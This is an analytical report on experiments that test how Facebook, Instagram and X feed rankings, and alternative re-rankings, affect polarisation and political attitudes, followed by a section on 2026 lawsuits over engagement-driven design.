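Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta, which they report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). In August 2020, survey invitations appeared at the top of American adults' Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, some of those who agreed to take part had a chronological feed and the others kept the ranked one. A press report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), puts the number of volunteers at about 40,000.

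The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration from outside, still thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

People with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user in the United States, and people with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The volunteers were therefore heavy users to begin with, and the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). These figures come from the research project's own summary, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The press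 report says the chronological group spent half as much time, and Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, says 73 per cent less, but both seem to have misread the comparison with average users. Iyer also reports that the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some people partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

The chronological figures below are calculated from the summary, which gives the usual share of each type of content and how much the chronological feed changed it.

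| Share of the feed | Facebook, usual | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, usual | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | no decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed also contained a smaller share of posts from like-minded sources (48.1 per cent, compared with 53.7 in the ranked feed) and from opposing sources (18.7 compared with 20.7), and a larger share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. People saw more political posts and more unreliable ones but fewer insults, and these changes could push polarisation in opposite directions.

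The researchers found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or whether people said they had voted. They had predicted that it would reduce polarisation.

Other trials from the same project changed only one part of the ranked feed. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes one in which about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. Political news in their feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31 per cent. Participants knew less about the news, because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

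A third trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. They saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but there was no detectable change in any of eight measures of their attitudes. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) published a fourth, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, which removed about 70 per cent of the content users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. It also had no measurable effect on the planned outcomes. The average user had seen little of this content, because a small number of people accounted for most of the exposure.

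### How small an effect the trials could detect

These experiments were large, so their null results are precise. Cunningham (2023) calculated that each of the first three could rule out an effect on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations.

He also asked how large an effect to expect. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or 0.03 SD a year. The researchers measured attitudes an average of about six weeks into the three-month trials. If Facebook's ranking had caused all of the growth in polarisation at a steady rate, and switching to a chronological feed stopped it at once, the two groups would differ by only 0.003 SD after six weeks, about a tenth of what the trial could detect.

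Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarisation. Polarisation was rising for two decades before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest in the groups least likely to be online. These are good reasons, but they don't come from the trials, which on their own are compatible with Facebook having had a large effect over many years or none at all.

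### The emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook's ranked feed, which Guess and colleagues used as their comparison, changed partway through the trial. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

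Bagchi's team used separate data from Meta on views of news links. From election day, 3 November, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that gap. Readers who don't take those measures into account could conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

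Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That partly answers the objection, but readers would not have known from this caveat that the system had changed during the study.

A rough calculation suggests that the ranked feed would have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one even without the emergency measures. If the measures cut such content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, the difference without them would have been 22 per cent (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78), about half the measured gap. The true figure could be higher or lower. The measures overlapped with only the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week trial, but a surge in false election claims may have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

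The objection matters less for political attitudes, because people answered those questions around 8 November on average, when the changes that followed election day had had little time to affect their answers. Facebook's earlier fixes to reshares and angry reactions probably matter more here. They had made the ranking less provocative by about the time the trial began, so the trial can't show what the 2018 version did.

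### Turning the ranking on at X

Almost everyone on Facebook in 2020 had used its ranked feed for years, so researchers could only test the effect of switching it off. On X in 2023, users could choose between a ranked feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following". This choice allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

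The researchers used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, whichever they had used before, and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks between July and September. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always complied.

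This produced two experiments. One compared people who switched the ranking on with similar people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compared people who switched the ranking off with people who kept it. In the table, P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the feed had no effect. For political attitudes, positive figures mean more conservative answers, or more pro-Kremlin answers on Ukraine.

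| Outcome | Ranking switched on | P | Ranking switched off | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | 0.014 | −0.06 SD | 0.081 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | 0.016 | +0.04 SD | 0.150 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.026 | 0.00 SD | 0.992 |
| Attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | 0.007 | +0.01 SD | 0.773 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 SD | 0.004 | +0.02 SD | 0.453 |
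| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.824 | 0.00 SD | 0.883 |

In the raw answers, 25.2 per cent of those who switched the ranking on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

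They did not become more Republican or more hostile to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are harder to shift in a few weeks than views on current events. The changes seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats changed little, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from outside experts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thought the political effect was probably a by-product of ranking for engagement. The most engaging political posts on X that summer happened to be conservative, but elsewhere they might lean another way. The experiment can't distinguish such a by-product from a deliberate political choice by X.

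### How an effect could outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranking changes whom people follow. In their account, it shows users posts from political activists, and users who follow some of those activists keep seeing their posts after returning to a chronological feed.

Suppose Ruth follows 60 accounts that each post once a day. The ranked feed shows her posts by four campaigners against closing the high street, who each post 15 times a day, and she follows them. If she then switches to the chronological feed, half of each day's new posts will come from the campaigners. The chronological feed doesn't limit frequent posters, so it may show her even more of the campaigners' posts than the ranked feed did.

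The researchers had evidence for each step. To test the first, they used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. Activists wrote 27.3 per cent of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5 per cent of those in the chronological feed. News organisations had a smaller share in the ranked feed, at 11.3 per cent compared with 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed, a larger difference than for liberal posts, which made up 33 and 32 per cent.

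For the second step, 2,387 participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of the people who switched the ranking on followed at least one conservative account by the end, against 8.0 per cent of those who didn't switch. The difference matters for the theory but involves few people, about 32 out of 270 compared with 23 out of 286. The net increase in activists followed was entirely conservative, even though the ranking had promoted liberal activists by about as many percentage points as conservative ones.

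In the third step, the team compared the chronological feeds that people in the two groups had, or would have had, at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched the ranking on. A chronological feed doesn't use the ranking, so the extra posts must have come largely from accounts that people had started to follow. This comparison relied on the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end, most of whom had probably started on the ranked feed and so belonged to the other experiment.

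People who switched the ranking off kept following much the same kinds of account. About 10 per cent of both those who switched and those who didn't followed a conservative account.

The average answers of the four groups fit this account quite well.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
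| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the ranking on gave answers close to those of long-standing users of the ranked feed. The answers of people who had switched it off stayed about the same. However, the people in the first two columns had chosen a different feed from those in the last two, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two groups were otherwise alike.

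The researchers also never switched the ranking off again for the people who had just switched it on, so nobody observed whether their new follows and opinions lasted without it. Other participants did switch it off, but they had built up their lists of followed accounts over years, and it is unclear how many of those accounts the ranking had suggested.

Opinions can also last without help from followed accounts. Someone persuaded by a month of posts that the Trump investigations are unfair may still think so after the posts stop, which would produce the same result when the ranking was switched off. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the ranking off and also remove the accounts people had followed because of it.

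### Is the difference between on and off real?

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the two effects differ. Each estimate has a margin of error, and an effect is easier to miss in a small group. Here, the test of switching the ranking off included 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 for switching it on, which makes its null result more convincing.

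Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the two effects were equal and opposite, and reported the results in their supplement. The published estimates also allow a rough check. Switching the ranking on changed the combined measure of attitudes by 0.124 SD, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.043. If switching it off had reversed this, the effect would have been −0.124, but it was +0.017, with a standard error of about 0.023. The difference is 0.141, and its standard error is √(0.043² + 0.023²), or about 0.049. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, 2.9 times its standard error, about four times in a thousand.

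The same calculation gives P of about 0.005 for policy priorities and 0.01 for Ukraine, but about 0.05 for the Trump investigations. The political asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, at least for the combined measure. For engagement, P is about 0.2, so switching the ranking off may well have undone the effect on how much people used X.

The result could still come from differences between the people in each group. Those who started on the chronological feed had at some point turned down X's default. They were slightly older, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for news. When the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, the results held. They accept that reweighting can't account for traits they didn't measure. A desire for control, for example, might lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and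 to react differently to a ranked one.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The study's 95 per cent range runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. With about 1,200 people, an effect on the combined measure had to reach roughly 0.085 SD to be statistically significant, so the study would have detected a true effect of 0.05 SD only if chance had exaggerated it in the sample.

The team also tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one effect appeared by chance. A strict correction for the seven summary outcomes in their main analysis would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. The result for the combined measure would still be significant, the one for Ukraine would be borderline, and those for policy priorities and the Trump investigations would not be significant. The team used the combined measure to address this problem, and its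 result deserves the most weight. A second experiment with several thousand people who had been using a chronological feed would be more informative than any further analysis of this one.

### Leaving Facebook altogether

Gauthier and colleagues think experiments in which people quit Facebook support their explanation. Quitting removes both the ranking and the posts from followed accounts. If the lasting effect comes from followed accounts, quitting should change attitudes even though switching to a chronological feed doesn't.

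In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for about a month and reported that political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham argues that this figure is misleading. The polarisation index included a question about how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who leave Facebook may see less of such news from their own side, which is a change in exposure rather than attitudes. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant (P = 0.09). Allcott and colleagues say the result holds when any one question is removed, but Cunningham doubts that a result that shrinks this much can be said to hold. The trial found no significant effect on either of its two measures of affective polarisation.

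Another deactivation experiment was part of the 2020 project with Meta. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom left their platform for the six weeks before the election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The direction of the effect matches the X result.

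This is weak support, because one of the two effects depends heavily on a question about what people saw, and the other may be due to chance. Even a firm result would be hard to interpret, because deactivation measures the effect of the whole platform, not just its ranking. People who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends and groups and have free time to fill.

### What turning the ranking off can rule out

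The Facebook result shows that, in the autumn of 2020, users' dislike of the other party depended little on whether the ranking kept running in their own feeds from week to week. A government that forced Facebook to offer chronological feeds would have had little reason to expect calmer voters by election day, and it might have exposed them to more unreliable content.

Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, add that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for judging what ranking does. (Ravi Iyer is a former Meta employee, not the author of the primer.) A feed that lists every post from every group and page differs greatly from one containing only friends' own posts, though both are chronological. They also cite an internal Facebook study in which large ranking changes had no measurable effect on answers to general survey questions about wellbeing, even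 with a bigger sample. In their experience, questions about specific recent encounters with content are more sensitive to such changes.

The X experiment shows why finding no effect from switching the ranking off doesn't prove that the ranking never had one. Someone who looked only at the 3,759 people in the second experiment would have concluded that X's ranking had no influence on political opinion.

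It is less clear that lasting follows explain the null result at Facebook, although Gauthier and colleagues suggest they do. Affective polarisation was a main outcome in both studies, and on X it didn't change even when people switched the ranking on, so there was no effect for the follows to preserve. The explanation could apply to opinions on issues, but a measure of how far apart people's opinions are can stay level while everyone moves in the same direction. The two studies agree on polarisation, but ranked feeds can still affect it under some conditions, since researchers who built their own rankings of X posts did change how warmly people felt towards the other party.

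Both experiments also changed only the participants' feeds, so neither could detect changes in what people write. In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, Munger expects the largest effects to be on the people who produce content. Milli and colleagues note that ranking may have shaped even the chronological feeds in their Twitter audit by influencing what people posted. To measure such effects, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities for long enough that the people writing posts adapt.

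## Feeds re-ranked to reduce hostility

Switching to a chronological feed changes the mix of news, friends' posts, insults and unreliable sources all at once. Researchers can test a narrower change by keeping a platform's ranking and moving only certain posts, such as those attacking the opposing political party, and they now do this without the platform's help.

### Changing a feed inside the browser

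The tool is a browser extension that volunteers add to Chrome or Edge. EurekAlert!, a science news service, compares it to an ad blocker. When a volunteer opens X, the site sends a batch of ranked posts. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears on the screen and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post. The server then sends the posts back in a new order.

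Re-ranking a feed takes a second or more, and the delay itself might change how people behave. Researchers therefore delay the control group's feed by the same amount but leave its posts in their original order. The method doesn't work in phone apps, and it can only rearrange posts the platform has already picked, unless the researchers supply others.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used an extension on X in the summer before the 2024 US presidential election. *Science* published a revised version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in 2025.

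A language model checked each political post for eight features that earlier research had linked to threats to democracy. These features included hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between parties and biased judgement of politicised facts. The researchers re-ranked posts with at least four of the eight, called hostile posts here. Hostile posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw before the re-ranking began.

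The study lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The table compares each treated group with its own control group.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
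|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Each next-day result is only just statistically significant (P ≈ 0.035). But the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation for both. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

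Oddly, showing people 23 per cent more hostile posts had about as large an effect as showing them 91 per cent fewer. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the added posts would have cooled feelings by only about 0.5 degrees. But the 95 per cent range for the measured effect of adding posts runs from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees, so the similar size of the two effects may be due to chance.

The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth was still present then, but nobody measured it afterward.

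In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert said the result appeared to contradict an earlier study that had the platform's approval. The difference can be explained by how much each intervention changed the feed. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil content by 1.4 percentage points, while the extension reduced the share of hostile posts at the top of people's X feeds by nearly ten points. The definitions differ, but the second change is clearly much larger. The size of the change may also explain why turning X's whole ranking on or off left affective polarisation unchanged, since ranked and chronological feeds in the 2023 audit differed by only about three hostile posts in a hundred.

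### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They held a competition for new rankings, took the three that expert judges chose, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans saw either the platforms' usual rankings or one of the five alternatives, which applied on all three sites.

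| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or personal experience |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations about liberals or conservatives |
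| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed |

The first two rankings used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Uprank Bridging averaged a post's scores for the six good qualities. The second ranking took the same average and subtracted half the post's average score for manipulative persuasion, such as fearmongering, and half its average score for toxicity, such as insults. If the post accusing Ruth's neighbours of hating shopkeepers averages 0.3 for good qualities, 0.8 for manipulative persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity, it gets 0.3 under the first ranking and 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.4 under the second. Both rankings moved posts by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

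Challenging Stereotypes used GPT-4o to find surprising posts, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also looked for posts that the user would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, or would probably agree with from sources they usually disagreed with. Add News took a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones, and matched them to topics already in the user's feed.

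### One post through a bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts valued by groups that usually disagree. X uses the same basic idea in Community Notes, which lets users add notes to misleading posts. Of the five rankings in the trial, Diverse Approval came closest to this definition. The two with "bridging" in their names scored posts on how they were written, without estimating what each side would think of them.

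Diverse Approval collected posts from a fixed list of sources, including news outlets, civil society groups and politicians. For each post, GPT-4o-mini estimated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find it, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The lower estimate became the post's bridging score, and a post needed at least 3 to qualify.

Suppose instead that the two groups are supporters and opponents of closing Ruth's high street to cars. A news outlet reports how shop takings changed in a town that tried it. The ratings below are invented.

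| Post | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on shop takings | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| "Anyone who backs the closure hates shopkeepers" | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| "The shopkeepers are just greedy" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Notice of a council meeting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The report qualifies and joins a pool of posts waiting to be shown. Both attacks fail because using the lower score prevents one side's enthusiasm from making up for the other's contempt. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from readers' stated preferences would have kept whichever attack the reader agreed with. The meeting notice also fails, because being inoffensive isn't enough to qualify.

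When Ruth opens the app, a classifier finds the posts about political and social issues in her next batch, including the one about hating shopkeepers. The server replaces them with posts from the pool that she hasn't seen, favouring those with higher bridging scores. The report on takings replaces the post about hating shopkeepers.

Ruth also loses any thoughtful post a friend has written about the closure, because the system replaces all political posts, whether or not they are divisive. From mid-November 2024, the real system would have rejected the report itself, because the researchers began to filter out local politics. They never systematically checked whether the model's predictions about each party matched what real Democrats and Republicans thought.

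### What changed over six months

In the table, an asterisk marks a result with a P below 0.05. The last three columns give changes in active minutes a day.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Reported experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 SD* | −0.016 SD | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
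| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044 SD* | −0.068 SD* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together, as published | −0.027 SD* | −0.038 SD* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD across the five rankings. The measure combined warmth towards each party with how comfortable people were having friends from each. The gap in warmth alone averaged about 40 degrees and narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which was just short of statistical significance (P ≈ 0.06). People seemed to feel a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant on its own.

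The published figures for time across all five rankings look wrong. They match, to within 0.001 minutes, the figures in the paper's supplement for the two Perspective rankings alone. A simple average of the five results gives −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same directions as the published ones, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

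People reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's preconceptions may be unpleasant, or that the new posts crowded out ones people valued. Crowding out can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced posts but had little effect on experiences.

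The other main survey outcomes didn't measurably change: wellbeing, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it. Even Add News left people no better at telling real headlines from false ones. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### How far to trust a small effect

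The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would lower the significance threshold to 0.005. The worsening of experiences, with a P of about 0.002, would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation, at about 0.02, would not. That correction may be too harsh on polarisation, which four of the five rankings were designed to reduce. The estimates for all five rankings also show polarisation falling, but they share one control group, so an unusual control group could have shifted them all in the same direction.

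The team's newsletter post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, acknowledges that 0.03 SD is small. The paper describes the 1.5-degree reduction as reversing two and a half years of polarisation, based on the gap's average growth in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the reduction is less than 4 per cent of the gap. The paper also compares it with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. The 2020 Facebook trials could rule out only effects above about 0.03 SD, so they might have missed one this small.

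These rankings may well have a larger effect if they also apply on phones. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about six minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, while their phones kept showing the usual feeds. But the researchers recruited only people who did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, and people who mostly use phones may respond differently. Among participants who had not used X in the browser before the rankings changed, polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant. The effect may depend largely on X, although the smaller sample also makes an effect harder to detect.

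The researchers screened about 250,000 people. About 17,100 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Those who left early can't have been reacting to the new rankings, because everyone kept the usual ones for at least two weeks after signing up. The treated and control groups later answered surveys at similar rates, so the comparison between them looks fair, but it describes unusually patient people.

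Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have reason to write more constructively. The European parties that complained to Facebook said they had adapted to its ranking. But writers could just as well learn to add a personal story and a few respectful phrases to their attacks, and a trial limited to volunteers' feeds couldn't show which they would do.

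### Who decides what counts as hostile

Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X study, told Northeastern Global News that the team chose not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship. Moving a post down is gentler than deleting it, but few people will see a post that takes several screens of scrolling to reach.

The categories involve political judgements. A voter may oppose cooperation between parties because she thinks the other side's policy is cruel, and people disagree about which candidates are undemocratic. Requiring four of the eight features protects posts that have only one of these. Piccardi and colleagues found that the effect on warmth didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans, but this doesn't establish that the model judged both parties' posts by the same standard.

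Perspective's definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, which would include anger at a real injustice. Suppose a neighbour of Ruth's writes that her disabled mother can no longer reach the chemist and that the councillors responsible should be ashamed. If the post scores 0.5 for good qualities, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, the harsher ranking gives it 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it loses more than half its score for being angry, even if it is true.

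Calmer feeds can favour people who are content with the way things are. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but their classifiers respond to how a post is written, and a just complaint may be furious. They also acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between affective polarisation and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their own results fit that view, because polarisation fell slightly but support for violence did not.

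X's existing ranking still isn't neutral, because its weights already affect which angry posts people see. The case for re-ranking is stronger when users choose it and can see which posts it moves, though the people who most dislike the other party may be the least likely to choose it.

### Whether engagement has to fall

Calmer feeds would probably reduce engagement on platforms somewhat. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested a news list that put popular items first. A click added one point to an item's popularity, and in one version, highlighting the item afterwards added another hundred. Readers with extreme views highlighted more, so their favourite items rose and readers with more moderate views began clicking on them. In simulations and an experiment with human participants,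 combining this reward with personalised lists made what people read more extreme and more polarised. The study did not measure whether their beliefs changed.

A ranking that promotes extreme posts doesn't necessarily keep people on a platform longest. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. When hostile posts were moved down, the repost rate was 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group. When hostile posts were added, it was 1.07 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent. Neither difference was significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial loss of engagement.

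The longer trial offers better evidence. With the ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, people spent about 16 per cent more time on X, 7 per cent less on Facebook and 12 per cent less on Reddit. Their total time across the three sites barely changed. They also liked, shared and otherwise reacted more on X, so its usual ranking was apparently not maximising their engagement.

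That disproves the claim that every platform must give up engagement to reduce hostility. But the 7 per cent loss on Facebook is large for a company that depends on advertising. The result also doesn't extend to bridging-based ranking in the strict sense, because Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation of the five and cut time on X by about 17 per cent.

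## Lawsuits and laws against feeds designed to hold attention

Facebook's leaked research on its 2018 ranking change was mainly about which posts people saw. American courts, California's legislature and the European Commission have since focused on how long people, especially children, keep watching and whether this harms them. Unlike researchers, who could only re-rank the feeds of volunteers, courts and regulators can force a company to change its product.

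### The Los Angeles verdict

In 2023 a young woman known in court papers as K.G.M. sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. She alleged that they had designed their apps to encourage compulsive use, and that this had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia as a child. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* lists the design features at issue as algorithmic amplification, beauty filters, constant notifications and endless scrolling. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

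Her case was about design because Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. If a video about dieting harms a girl, the platform can point to whoever made it, but her lawyers can blame the company's own product if the harm comes from the app keeping her watching until two in the morning. This distinction is harder to maintain for a recommender system than for a notification, because endless scrolling holds people's attention only if the videos interest them.

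A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay about two-thirds. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies were appealing by mid-July, according to 650 KENI's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

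The verdict is weak evidence about feeds in general. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not in one person's case, and nobody could observe how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram. The jury also considered several features together, so the verdict doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

Her case was the first of about 1,600 claims in a consolidated action, and lawyers expected it to guide the rest. Juries have had little chance to confirm or contradict its outcome. Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit* reports that the next two teenagers' cases chosen for trial ended in settlement or withdrawal, and that a school district settled with all the companies. By the end of October, Snap was the only defendant left in the second Los Angeles trial.

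### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of putting engagement and advertising revenue ahead of children's safety. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young users and ordered it to pay $375 million.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence without a jury on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a claim states have traditionally brought over things like blocked roads and polluted water. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right of that kind (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). On 6 August Biedscheid ruled against the company, writing that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund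 to remedy the damage.

The judge did not order Meta to make its algorithm maximise something else, because he thought changes to the algorithm would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, 2026). He left infinite scroll and autoplay alone for the same reasons (KANW, *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). He did limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and he restricted notifications and required warnings. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

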